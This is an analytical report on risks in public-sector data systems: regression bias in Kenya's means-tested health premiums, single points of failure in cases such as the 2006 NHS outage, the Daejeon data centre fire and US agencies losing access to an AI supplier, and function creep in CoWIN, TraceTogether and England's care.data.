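The errors at the extremes come from how regression works and would occur even if the survey were perfect. If ten households give identical answers to all the questions, the model has to give them the same estimate, and the best one is roughly their average. The model therefore overestimates how well off the poorest household is and underestimates the richest.

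The size of the effect depends on R². Let *y* be the logarithm of a household's true consumption, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let *ŷ* be the model's prediction. The prediction error, *y* − *ŷ*, is uncorrelated with *ŷ*, because if it were correlated, different weights would have fitted the data better. It follows that the covariance of *ŷ* and *y* equals the variance of *ŷ*. R² is the variance of *ŷ* divided by the variance of *y*, so it is also the slope of the line that relates the average prediction to the truth:

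E[*ŷ* | *y*] = μ + R²(*y* − μ)

This is exact if *y* and *ŷ* are jointly normal (they follow a two-dimensional bell curve), and otherwise it is the best straight-line approximation. So the average prediction for households with a given true value is only R² times as far from the mean as that value is.

A rural household whose log consumption is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean would be among the poorest 7%. If the standard deviation (σ) is 0.6, its log consumption is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 below the mean. With an R² of 0.46, the average prediction for such households is only 0.46 × 0.9 = 0.414 below the mean, which is too high by 0.486. Since e^0.486 is about 1.63, the model would typically estimate this household's consumption at about 1.6 times its real level, and a premium of 2.75% of the estimate would be about 4.5% of what the household really consumes.

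Repeating the calculation with other values of R² shows how much a better model would help. The well-off household in the table is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the figures leave out the KSh300 minimum.

| R² | Typical estimate for the poor household, relative to the truth | Real premium, poor household | Real premium, well-off household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.46 times | 6.8% | 1.1% |
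| 0.46 (Kenya, rural) | 1.63 times | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| 0.66 (Kenya, urban) | 1.36 times | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.80 | 1.20 times | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 1.00 times | 2.75% | 2.75% |

These are typical values, and individual households vary around them. Under the same assumptions, the rural model's estimate would be at least slightly too high for about 95% of households as poor as the one in the example.

Stretching the predictions back out, by dividing each one's distance from the mean by R², would give the poor the right estimate on average but would also magnify the random errors. In the rural example, about a third of equally poor households would get an estimate either nearly double or about half their real consumption. The authority would no longer overcharge the poor as a group, but it would overcharge many of them by more than before.

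### What the designers chose and what the consultants proposed

The designers knew about the problem. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told Africa Uncensored that the government could either try to classify poor households correctly, at the cost of underestimating the rich, or try to classify rich households correctly, at the cost of overestimating the poor. It chose the second option. He reasoned that a rich person who pays too little will never report it, while a poor person who pays too much can appeal. This makes sense if appeals work. An engineer who helped to build the model also recalled the government asking whether it could have "a higher yield".

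If the designers did tilt the real model in this way, the reconstruction would not show it, because it uses an ordinary regression that treats overestimates and underestimates alike. The real system might then overcharge poor households more than the published figures suggest.

IDinsight, a data consultancy that the authority hired, reviewed the system shortly before its launch in October 2024 and called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". It proposed a new first stage that would sort households into low, middle and high income, after which separate models within each group would place every household in an income band. The consultants also recommended dropping some questions about possessions and family members from the first stage and adding fixed rules. One rule would put every household whose head was retired, a housewife or out of work into the band from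 KSh5,000 to KSh10,000.

IDinsight estimated that the changes made predictions for low-income households 7% better and improved the model slightly overall. It gave no accuracy figures, because it had no current, nationally representative data, and it did not guarantee an improvement. Lighthouse Reports rebuilt the new version and tested it on the 2021 survey, where it put 47% of households in the right band, compared with 54% for the original regression. Both versions made predictions that were too high for nearly half of low-income households.

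The two results may be compatible, because IDinsight collected some data of its own in 2024, and rules that suit that year could easily do worse on households from 2021. It is also unclear whether "7%" means seven percentage points or a 7% improvement on a lower figure. Neither test used a recent national sample, so nobody knows which version would be more accurate now. The authority told the reporters in November 2025 that it was still using the original regression.

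### The authority's defence

The Social Health Authority responded within days of the investigation, and Bosire's *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions* gives the fullest account of its case. The old insurance fund had charged informal workers a flat fee, which could take up to 5% of a poor worker's income, while some high earners paid as little as 0.17%. The new scheme charges everyone the same percentage, and the authority called proxy means testing a "globally recognised best practice", used in Colombia and Indonesia. The government identifies the poorest households from its records and pays their premiums in full. Members who think their premium is wrong can ask for a review, and those who cannot pay at once can use an instalment plan called Lipa SHA Pole Pole.

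In the table above, a model with an R² of 0 could not distinguish between households, so it would charge them all the same amount, as a flat fee does. A flat fee takes about six times as large a share of the poor household's consumption as of the well-off household's. That ratio is about 2.6 for the rural model and 1.8 for the urban one. So the model probably divides the cost more fairly than the old fee did, although it falls well short of charging everyone the same percentage.

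Many poor households could still pay more than before. The old fee was KSh500 a month, and a 2.75% premium exceeds that once estimated income passes about KSh18,200. According to Nyambura (2026), in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*, the authority reported that 45% of assessed households fall in the KSh300–500 band, 47% in the KSh501–850 band and 7.5% in higher bands. By these figures, more than half owe more than the old fee. Some of them are well off and ought to pay more. But the new scheme is compulsory, whereas informal workers could choose whether to join the old fund.

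The authority cites the same figures as evidence that the model favours low-income households, since 92% owe KSh850 or less. But a household that is charged KSh850 when it should owe KSh300 pays nearly three times the correct premium and still counts towards the 92%. A model whose predictions were too close to the middle would also put most households into a few neighbouring bands. The authority's claim that 54% of formal employees now pay less is not evidence about the model, because their premiums are based on their actual salaries.

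The comparison with Colombia and Indonesia is limited, because a household that such a test wrongly leaves out of a grant is no poorer than before. In Kenya, a household whose income the test overestimates gets a larger bill and may lose its cover if it cannot pay. Grace, a volunteer who registers people in a poor part of Nairobi, told Africa Uncensored that most of the people she registers owe KSh650 a month. The article puts this at 10% or more of income for those below the poverty line. It seems to compare a household's bill with a poverty line that Kenya's statisticians set per adult, which would make the figure about right for someone living alone but too high for a family.

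Few members seem to be paying. By March 2026 the scheme had 16.8 million principal members, 12.6 million of them in the informal sector, but only 4.78 million active contributors, according to allAfrica. Employers deduct the premiums of the 4.2 million formal members, so nearly all of those members were probably active, which would leave only about 600,000 active informal members. Wrong premiums cannot be the only reason, since people may also be unwilling to pay for a scheme whose hospitals complain of unpaid claims. Those who do pay can benefit greatly. President William Ruto gave the example of a farmer who paid KSh840 a month and had a kidney transplant that cost KSh966,000.

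A fair comparison of proxy means testing with the alternatives would need a new national survey of households' actual consumption. Researchers could then calculate what each household would owe under the authority's actual weights, the old flat fee and other options, such as a rate for each area. They would also need to know which households the state already subsidises, who pays, and who goes without treatment. No such study seems to exist, and Lighthouse Reports says its analysis cannot show whether proxy means testing is better or worse than the alternatives.

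Other ways of selecting poor households also lead to mistakes. *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem*, a peer-reviewed study from January 2026, examined an earlier Kenyan programme that gave poor households free insurance. Its researchers interviewed 23 officials and other people involved and held a workshop with 57 more. The programme was meant to select households centrally, but gaps in the national data led counties to take over, each with its own methods. The study reports that poor households missed out there too, partly because the health workers selecting households had too few resources. Interviewees nevertheless worried that the new model would miss local ideas of what poverty is and that applicants could manipulate it.

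### What a more capable model would fix

A more capable model could find patterns that a linear regression misses. A bicycle might be a sign of wealth in one county and of a long walk to work in another, and a regression that gives bicycles a single weight cannot capture that difference. In *Predicting Poverty*, Verme (2025) deleted incomes from a complete dataset in various patterns and had different models fill in the gaps. Random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, was the most accurate in most scenarios, mainly because it was better at the extremes. The study used incomes, so its results may not carry over to consumption.

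The gains look smaller once a model has to guide payments. Yamin used survey data from nine African countries to simulate cash transfers to poor households. He scored each method from 0%, for paying nothing, to 100%, for a government that knew everyone's consumption exactly. An ordinary regression scored 14.6%, and XGBoost, a much more flexible machine learning method, scored 20.7%.

Yamin's rule, a different way of using the ordinary regression, did better than either, though it still achieved only 24.5% of what perfect information would. The usual rule treats each prediction as exact, so it concentrates the money on households with the lowest estimates, many of which are low by chance. Yamin's rule adjusts each estimate for its uncertainty, then spreads smaller payments over more households. It reached about 1.8 times as many poor people with the same budget.

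Kenya's authority could apply a similar idea to premiums by charging a household the minimum unless the model predicted with fairly high confidence that it could afford more. The authority would bill less, but it might lose less revenue than the lower bills suggest if most of the households it now overcharges do not pay at all.

Even a better model will give the same estimate to two families that give the same answers, though one may be much poorer. The rule that the average prediction lies R² times as far from the mean as the truth also holds for any model that predicts such averages well. New kinds of data, such as the phone records and satellite images that researchers have tried, could raise R². But even with an R² of 0.8, far higher than that of Kenya's rural model, the poor household in the table would still pay 3.3%.

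The survey was also about three years old when Kenya's scheme began. IDinsight warned that it contained few households from the poorest areas, and that several economic shocks had hit the country since interviewers collected the answers. A more flexible model trained on the same survey would learn the same outdated patterns, perhaps more precisely, from just as few very poor households. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) describes research in Burkina Faso that compared a proxy means test with communities' rankings of their own households. The test was better at identifying poor households at first, but it lost accuracy faster, and after one year the community rankings were better.

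The minimum premium would also remain. KSh300 is 2.75% of about KSh10,900, so any household with a lower monthly income pays a higher percentage even if the model estimates its income perfectly. Parliament or the health ministry would have to change the minimum.

Some hardship also begins after registration. Peris Nduta, whom Lighthouse Reports interviewed, washed other people's clothes for a living until she broke her leg in a fall and could no longer work. She could not keep up the premium payments she needed to make to get further treatment. Losing her job would not have changed her roof, her walls or her schooling, so a model that relied on them would probably have given her much the same premium as before. IDinsight's rule for households whose head was out of work would have put her in a low premium band if she headed her household, but it would also have put a wealthy retired couple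 in that band.

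## Single points of failure

Kenya's model makes errors in individual households' premiums, but other failures stop a service for everyone at once. The cause is often a single point of failure, a component with no independent replacement, such as a machine, a building or a company.

A spare helps only if it is independent of the original. If a hospital keeps two servers in one room, a fire can destroy both. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components meant to back each other up.

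Two related problems can grow while a service runs well. Supplier lock-in means a customer can't leave a supplier without great cost or delay. Data concentration means one system holds so many people's records that a single theft could expose them all. A backup doesn't protect against such a theft and may make one more likely, since thieves can target either copy.

### The outage of July 2006

Under the National Programme for IT, CSC ran patient administration systems for NHS trusts in the North West and West Midlands of England. Hospitals relied on these systems to identify patients, book admissions and operating theatres, and keep track of case notes, though the systems did not usually hold clinical notes. CSC's £973 million contract required round-the-clock service. The company had a main data centre in Maidstone, Kent, and a second centre that should have taken over automatically if the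 first failed.

At 10am on Sunday 30 July 2006, storage equipment at the Maidstone data centre failed after a power interruption, and the second centre did not take over. The failure cut off 72 primary care trusts, which ran local health services, and 8 acute trusts, according to an official statement in E-Health Insider's *CSC failure leaves 80 trusts without IT systems* (2006). Those eight acute trusts had two-thirds of the hospital systems the programme had installed by then.

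NHS Connecting for Health, the agency in charge, said only that the "nature of the incident" had kept the backup from working immediately. *The day an uninterruptible NHS data centre went down* (alaninbelfast, 2006), a blog post that draws on the trade press, quotes a CSC spokesman as saying that several of the centre's uninterruptible power supplies, which keep equipment running through a power cut, were off for maintenance at the time. The blogger concluded that the main site, with neither mains power nor batteries, could not trigger the switch to the second site. If that is right, the second centre was not independent, because it needed a signal from the site that had failed. The post puts the data centre in Tunbridge Wells instead of Maidstone, so its other details may also be unreliable.

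The Register's *NHS recovery crank-started* (2006) reported that CSC had promised to have 50 trusts running again by midday on Tuesday. Some trusts regained access but found the systems so slow that staff could not log in, according to E-Health Insider's *NHS IT systems in NWWM slow to recover* (2006). The agency first said on Thursday afternoon that every trust had access again.

On Wednesday 2 August the agency said it had received no reports of any effect on patient care. But *E-mail reveals outage disrupted patient care* (2006) describes an internal email that E-Health Insider obtained from Birmingham Children's Hospital. The hospital's director of operations wrote that its paper procedures were based on an outage of 12 hours at most. The hospital could no longer tell where patients' notes were, which affected outpatient clinics and wards. University Hospital Birmingham, which got its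 system back late on Tuesday, described the effect on patients as minimal. Its main difficulty was that staff could not see which beds were free. A spokesperson added that an outage of more than three days would have caused far more disruption.

The Manchester Evening News later reported that the failure had affected the care of about 2,000 patients in Greater Manchester, because staff could not open the booking systems for appointments and operations. It also reported that CSC would pay £600,000 towards the cost of making provisional bookings on paper and matching them to the computer records. E-Health Insider's *CSC to pay £600,000 compensation to NHS* (2007) attributes the figure to an NHS board paper, on which CSC would not comment. If the figure is correct, the payment averaged £7,500 for each trust that lost its systems and was about 0.06% of the contract's value.

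That same week, the agency confirmed that CSC would take over Accenture's contracts for the North East and the East, giving CSC three of the programme's five regions. When CSC had another outage on 10 February 2009, it used its disaster recovery arrangements and resumed service during the day, according to The Register (2009). CSC said the failure affected only a small number of trusts.

### From four suppliers to two

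The Department of Health had split England between four companies, which gave the programme some redundancy because one supplier could take over another's region. CSC replaced Accenture, and BT took on part of Fujitsu's work in the South after the Department ended Fujitsu's contract in 2008. Each replacement reduced that redundancy, and after the second only BT and CSC remained.

In 2009 the Committee of Public Accounts, which examines government spending for Parliament, questioned whether the two companies could meet their commitments. It also asked the Department to consider how having only two suppliers affected its negotiating position.

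After Fujitsu left, BT agreed to deliver 35 of the South's original 90 systems for £454 million. The National Audit Office found that the three hospital systems in this contract cost about 47% more than the same system in London, though BT said it was delivering them differently. No hospital trust in the South received a new system between Fujitsu's departure and March 2011, but BT moved the seven hospitals that already had Fujitsu's systems onto its own service and upgraded four of them.

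In the North, Midlands and East, the Department began negotiating in December 2009 to cut at least £500 million from CSC's contracts, and it still had no agreement by May 2011. It was considering ending the contracts, but that would have left BT as the only regional supplier. Under the original terms, the Department could also owe a supplier for lost income if a trust chose not to install a system. It had paid £36.1 million in such compensation by March 2008, according to the National Audit Office, and could recover most of that only if the installations went ahead later.

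Supplier exits explain only part of the extra cost. London kept the same supplier throughout, yet the average cost of a hospital system there seems to have risen by at least 18%, largely because the Department paid for versions tailored to each trust. The 47% gap between the South and London is therefore better evidence of what it cost to replace a supplier, although the two services were not identical.

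### CoWIN's portal and the 2023 data exposure

Every online way to book a vaccination in India depended on one platform, CoWIN, so if it had failed, they would all have failed. Vaccination centres could have used paper records to keep serving people who were already there, but in May 2021 that would not have helped people aged 18 to 44 who had not yet booked.

CoWIN also put the records of everyone vaccinated against COVID-19 in one place. In June 2023 Indian media reported that a Telegram bot was giving out vaccinated people's personal data. The Hindu reported that on 12 June the health ministry called the reports of a breach "without any basis and mischievous in nature". According to Udayavani's *Govt refutes claims of CoWIN data breach; CERT-In reviews matter*, the ministry said CoWIN released data only to someone who entered a one-time password. The ministry also cited an initial report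 from CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity response team, which found that the bot's database was not directly accessing CoWIN's.

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister for information technology, wrote that the bot seemed to be using previously stolen data. The Federal reported that opposition politicians asked how, in that case, the data could be safe.

Businessworld reported that the security firm CloudSEK had suggested another route. The firm thought the people behind the bot had probably collected records with stolen login details, and did not think they had the whole database. In March 2022 someone on a Russian cybercrime forum had advertised access to CoWIN in the state of Tamil Nadu, which CloudSEK traced to a health worker's account. The firm cautioned that the claims still needed checking.

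The ministry and CloudSEK could both be right about the database, because someone with a health worker's password does not need to break into it. But if CloudSEK is right, the records' security depended on health workers' accounts as well as one-time passwords, since those accounts could open other people's records. There seems to be no reliable count of the people whose data the bot exposed. Limiting how many records each account could open might have helped, but a second data centre would not have.

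### The Daejeon data centre fire

On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, South Korea, while workers were moving the lithium-ion batteries that protected the servers from power cuts. The fire directly damaged 96 of the 647 government systems at the site, according to *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze* (Lee, 2025). Hundreds of others went offline because they shared the building.

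Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports figures the service gave a lawmaker's office. Only 28 of the 647 systems (4.3%) had a standby server elsewhere that could take over immediately. Another 19 had a copy of their data on separate storage, which takes longer to bring into use. None of the 96 destroyed systems had a standby server.

The fire also destroyed G-Drive, where officials kept their working documents. About 191,000 civil servants in 74 agencies reportedly lost every file they had stored there. The drive had no outside backup because its storage was very large and slow.

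The interruption came just before Chuseok, a major national holiday, and affected postal deliveries, mobile identity cards, the main website for government paperwork and the system for reserving cremations. According to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*, the government later counted 709 affected systems and announced on 30 December, 95 days after the fire, that it had restored them all. Parliament put 343.4 billion won into the next year's budget to improve disaster recovery and gradually move the ageing centre.

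The national system for reporting infectious diseases was down for about a month. The Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency took the most urgent reports through its telephone hotline, and within a day it had created online forms for most of the others. It could do this because the reports needed little essential information. A hospital booking system or a set of medical histories would be much harder to rebuild that quickly.

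### How much a second supplier helps

If a service has two suppliers and either can run it alone, it stops only when both are down. Suppose each is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down 0.005 × 0.005, or 0.0025%, of the time on average, which is about 13 minutes a year.

Now suppose that 10% of each supplier's downtime has a cause that hits both, such as a failure at a cloud company they both use. Let *q* be the share of time each supplier is down and *β* the share of that downtime with a common cause, which reliability engineers call the beta factor:

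Hours both are down = 8,760 × [*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)²]

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to overlap. With *q* = 0.005 and *β* = 0.1, the first is 4.38 hours and the second is 0.18, for a total of about 4.6 hours a year. The total is roughly 20 times as long as with independent suppliers.

| Share of downtime with a common cause | Hours a year with both suppliers down |
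|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 0.7 |
| 5% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 4.6 |
| 20% | 8.9 |
| 100% | 43.8 |

With shared causes at 10%, adding a third supplier with the same weakness would only reduce the total from 4.6 to 4.4 hours. Cutting shared causes to 5% would nearly halve the 4.6 hours.

The formula also assumes that the switch to the second supplier always works. If it failed one time in 20, that alone would add about 2.2 hours of downtime a year, even with fully independent suppliers. The switch to CSC's second centre failed in 2006, which is why some organisations rehearse it. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody seems to have published a good estimate of *β* for companies that supply AI to governments. An average can also hide one very long outage, such as the one in Daejeon.

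### Agencies that lost access to an AI model

In 2026, US agencies lost access to an AI supplier because of a dispute over how its models could be used, not an equipment failure. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products, with a six-month phase-out. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* and the Reuters reporters Satter and Rozen describe how civilian agencies responded.

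| Agency | Use of Claude | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Coding, by about 100 engineers | Engineers moved to tools from OpenAI and Google, easily according to a spokesman | FedScoop |
| State Department | StateChat, an internal chatbot with thousands of users | Switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by Monday | Satter and Rozen |
| Health and Human Services | General use across the department | Shut off access at once and pointed staff to ChatGPT and Gemini | FedScoop; Satter and Rozen |
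| NASA | One pilot chatbot and one planned chatbot | No clear replacement, but planned to meet the deadline | FedScoop |
| Office of Personnel Management | Early trial for summaries, drafting and decision support | Stopped shortly after the president's announcement and expected no effect on its work | FedScoop |

The State Department could switch models quickly because it had designed StateChat to work with several. TechRadar reports that the change from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to an older model still caused some early problems. A replacement model may follow the same instructions differently, so an agency needs to test it on the agency's own tasks before relying on it as a backup.

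The Department of Health and Human Services turned off general access to Claude before asking its divisions to identify which of their systems depended on it. Such dependence can be hard to find. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, used Claude to review possible cyberattacks through an Andesite AI product, which accessed the model through Amazon's cloud. FedScoop reviewed the public AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic. The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, despite the department's 100 engineers.

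These agencies mostly used the model for office work, and several were still testing it, so the episode caused little visible harm. A similar episode could cause more harm if a model handled benefit claims or the first contact with patients.

A second interruption came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic said this forced it to withdraw both models from all users. Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 that month (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 30 June, but Mythos 5 came back only for US organisations that the government had approved (AP, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026).

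On 26 June, OpenAI also limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to approved customers at the administration's request. For a few days, customers without approval could use neither company's newest model. The suppliers are competitors with separate technology, but both had to respond to the same government. If a health ministry outside the United States uses one American supplier as its main provider and another as its backup, a decision in Washington could cause both to fail. The ministry would be less exposed if it could fall back on an older model or one that it ran on its own computers.

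The courts did not settle the dispute quickly. On 28 August a district court ruled against the government, as FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports. Four weeks later, in a separate case under a different rule, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could keep removing Claude (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

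Many agencies have nevertheless returned to Claude or started using it. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local bodies were using it by late October, and that use in federal civilian agencies had grown about 20-fold in a year. A new agreement gives governments a 40% discount.

### Unannounced changes and repeated errors

A rented model can also change while it stays available. The company hosting it may install a new version, adjust its safety filters or change its default settings, so an agency that tested the model in March may be using something different in June. Kenya's regression, by contrast, gives the same household the same estimate until someone edits the weights.

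This worry came up in the appeals court, where Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do certain national security work. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling. Any customer that cannot inspect a model has a milder version of this problem, since it can only notice a change by its effects. A contract can fix the version for a time, but suppliers eventually retire old versions.

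When many services use one model, they may make the same mistake about the same people. Suppose a person applies to three services, each of which wrongly turns away 5% of eligible applicants. If the errors are independent, all three turn away about 1 eligible applicant in 8,000. If all three use one model that makes the same error each time, the rate is 1 in 20. If 10% of the errors have a shared cause, the rate is about 1 in 200.

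The average applicant faces the same number of wrong refusals in all three cases, but with a shared model the refusals repeatedly fall on the same people, who then have nowhere else to turn. An official who looks at one service at a time would see a 5% error rate in each and could easily miss the overlap.

Using different brands of software may do little to remove a single point of failure. In UK central government, a few departments may use both ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft's Copilot, according to the National Audit Office. But Microsoft has built Copilot largely on models from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so the two tools could share some errors.

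### The case for central systems

Central systems can still be more reliable than what they replace. The National Audit Office found that the National Programme's suppliers met most of their availability targets over the 18 months to March 2008. The targets were usually 99.9%, which allows about 9 hours of downtime a year. But that period began just after the 2006 outage, and a trust that was offline for four full days that summer had about 11 years' worth of allowed downtime.

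Hospitals could do worse running their own systems. After the government had broken up the programme, a programme manager told a conference that about 60% of London's hospital trusts had no IT disaster recovery system, IEEE Spectrum reported. A trust whose own system was down 0.5% of the time would lose about 44 hours a year, compared with 9 on a shared system that met its uptime target. But with separate systems, a trust that lost its records could usually send patients to a neighbour whose computers were working, whereas in 2006 many of the neighbours were offline too.

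Central purchasing can also save money, particularly on standard services. The programme's first benefits statement estimated savings of £208 million by March 2007, more than 90% of them from the broadband network. Anthropic estimates that its discounts will save the US government $1 billion, though this is the seller's own figure and depends on how much agencies buy.

A central system can control access more consistently and keep a record of it. NHS staff needed a smartcard and a passcode to open care records, and the auditors thought the NHS might know more than before about who had looked at a record. They also warned that security still depended on what individual staff did. If CloudSEK's account is right, CoWIN had this weakness, because a stranger could use one health worker's login to access records in a national system.

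Central systems make sense if the government spends some of the savings on a backup that does not share the main system's weaknesses. South Korea put 647 systems in one centre but gave only 28 of them a standby server. A backup may cost less for AI, because many suppliers charge by use. Anthropic's agreement with the US government, for example, has no minimum spend, so an agency could keep a second model on the same terms and pay mainly for the staff time to test it.

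## Function creep

A central system can run for years without a fault and still harm people if the government starts using it, or the data in it, for something they never agreed to. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) pointed out that hundreds of publications a year criticised this kind of change, yet nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. Koops defined function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative" change in what a data-processing system properly does, meaning that the system's job changes in kind and hardly anyone notices at the time. This makes the change open to challenge.

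Most changes to a system are ordinary improvements. Koops argues that function creep differs from innovation because the people responsible do not acknowledge that the change is big enough to need discussion. If a clinic uses patients' appointment history to predict who might miss a visit, that is ordinary reuse as long as it tells them and lets them refuse, but quietly passing the same predictions to an insurer would be function creep.

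Three questions separate the two in most cases:

1. Does the new use differ from what the public body said when it collected the data or introduced the system?
2. Did someone with the authority to do so decide openly to allow it?
3. Could the people affected find out in time to object, and would an objection have had any effect?

A new use is function creep if the purpose has changed and either the decision was not made openly or people had no real chance to object. Theft, which CloudSEK suspected in the 2023 CoWIN exposure, is a different problem because nobody in government chose the new use.

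The test does not show whether a new use is a good idea. Its result also depends on how precisely the public body stated the original purpose, since almost anything a health ministry does could count as "improving health". The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is meant to prevent this by requiring "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and barring later uses incompatible with them. But Kornweitz's essay for the AI Now Institute, *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, notes that it is often unclear which uses are incompatible, and that police and intelligence agencies can often override the rule.

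| System | Original purpose | New use | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWIN, India | Booking and recording COVID-19 vaccinations | Creating health IDs that can link a person's medical records | Health ministry, by official notice |
| TraceTogether, Singapore | Finding people exposed to COVID-19 | Police investigation of a murder | Nobody specifically, because police had a general power |
| care.data, England | Patients' own care by their GPs | National database for planning and research | NHS England |
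| GP Data for Planning and Research, England | Patients' own care by their GPs | Planning and research, replacing an older collection | NHS Digital, the national data agency |
| Federated Data Platform, England | Coordinating, planning and delivering care | Critics fear misuse but have not shown a new use | The government, through a contract with Palantir |

### Health IDs created through CoWIN

On 1 January 2021, two weeks before vaccinations began, India's health ministry issued a notice that allowed the voluntary use of Aadhaar numbers to create health IDs for people getting the vaccine, as Inc42's *Aadhaar-Linked Digital Health IDs To Be Piloted In India's Covid Vaccination Drive* reported. The ID is a 14-digit number that can connect a person's records from different hospitals and laboratories. According to the Centre for Internet & Society, CoWIN's privacy policy called it "purely optional".

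It often did not work that way at the vaccination centres. The Caravan's *COVID-19 vaccine beneficiaries were assigned unique health IDs without their consent* (2021) describes Sweta Sundar, who went with three relatives to a school in Delhi for their first doses. Staff insisted on seeing Aadhaar details, although the government accepted six other documents. When she got home, she found a health ID on her certificate and did not know what it was.

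A doctor who ran vaccinations at a private hospital told the magazine that when staff chose Aadhaar, CoWIN opened a window stating that the person had consented to a health ID, and that most staff ticked the box without asking. Aadhaar was also quicker, because with any other document staff had to photograph both it and the person and upload the pictures. The doctor said that in January a district magistrate had set a target number of IDs for health workers' vaccinations. The magistrate did not answer the magazine's questions.

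The National Health Authority gave ThePrint a different account, saying that vaccinators explained the ID and collected consent before creating one. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Ayushman Bharat Health Accounts* (2024) repeated this in Parliament and put the number of IDs created through CoWIN at 129.8 million. Business Standard's *Health ID* defends the scheme on the grounds that nobody can link medical records to an ID without the person's consent and that people can opt out.

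Neither side can prove how many people agreed, because the database shows the same ticked box whether or not staff asked first. The Caravan spoke to six people with IDs and a few doctors, enough to show that the problem was real but not how common it was.

ThePrint's *Used Aadhaar for Covid vaccine?* reported in late September 2021 that CoWIN had 711 million registrations and had created 122.7 million IDs, about one for every six registrations. Over the next three years, registrations rose by nearly 400 million, but the total number of IDs rose by only about 7 million. Such a sharp drop in the rate would be hard to explain if most people had been choosing the ID for themselves. Staff probably ticked the box less readily after the press coverage, although deleted accounts could also have lowered the later figure.

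When Modi launched the government's new digital health programme nationally that September, 98.5% of its IDs had come through CoWIN. By July 2026 the programme had more than 930 million accounts with 1.04 billion linked records, according to IANS's *Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission links over 104 crore health records* (2026).

Under the three-question test, whether this was function creep depends on what happened at the desk. The ministry had announced the new use, so people whom staff asked had a real choice. For people like Sundar, it was function creep. They also had little legal protection, since India had no data protection law at the time.

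CoWIN's data was also reaching other organisations. In September 2021 the Internet Freedom Foundation, C-HELP and the FMES-HEaL Institute wrote to the National Health Authority, objecting to how a new interface called "Know Your Customer's/Client's Vaccination Status" worked (*Letter to the National Health Authority*, 2021).

### TraceTogether and the police

Singapore's TraceTogether, an app or a small portable token, used Bluetooth to record which users had been close to each other. The records did not include locations and stayed encrypted on the device, which deleted them after 25 days. The government published the code so that outsiders could check it.

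None of this protected the contact-tracing data from a general police power. Balakrishnan (2021), the minister in charge, told Parliament in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* that the police could use the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) to order anyone involved in a criminal investigation to hand over their phone or token. He conceded, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier." The same power covers bank and phone records. The police had access to contact-tracing data without any official deciding to grant it, because nobody had exempted the data from this power.

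People had joined on a different understanding. Privacy worries slowed take-up at first, but it rose to almost 80% after the government gave assurances and made the system compulsory for entering some public places, according to Inquirer's *Singapore admits police can access contact-tracing data*. The opposition MP Sylvia Lim (2021), in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, argued that the government could have avoided the row if it had been clear about police powers from the start.

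Within a month, the government introduced an urgent bill. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), a statement from Singapore's digital ministry, explains that agencies could use the data only for contact tracing, except in investigations of seven categories of serious offence, such as murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. The restriction overrode every other law. An official who misused the data could face a fine of S$20,000, two years in prison, or both. The government also had to delete the data after the pandemic.

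This law changed police access from function creep into a use that Parliament had openly approved and limited. The 25-day deletion rule also helped, because by the time of the debate almost all the data on people's devices dated from after the minister's admission. But people who objected still could not easily stop using the system, since they needed it to enter some buildings. The rise in participation from 78% in early January to more than 80% by 1 February is therefore weak evidence of whether people still trusted the government.

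The government seems to have kept to the law. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (2022) stated that police had requested the data only once, for a murder in May 2020. MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) announced that the government had deleted all the other data by 1 February 2024. The police will keep the murder-case data indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence.

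### Three disputes over English patient data

Patients give their GPs information so that the GPs can treat them. In England, the health service has tried more than once to use GP records for planning and research as well. Each time, the government could show that it had made the decision openly, but problems arose over whether patients could object.

The care.data programme aimed to copy anonymised GP records into a central database, according to brainstrust's *The NHS closes its care.data programme*. The Conversation's *Care.data has been scrapped, but your health data could still be shared* reports that about 700,000 patients chose an opt-out that should have applied immediately, and that the Health and Social Care Information Centre, which would have run the database, ignored it until April 2016. It adds that the GP records were never transferred. The National Data Guardian's *Review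 of Data Security, Consent and Opt-Outs* (2016) proposed a stronger opt-out than the programme had planned, and the government closed care.data when the review came out.

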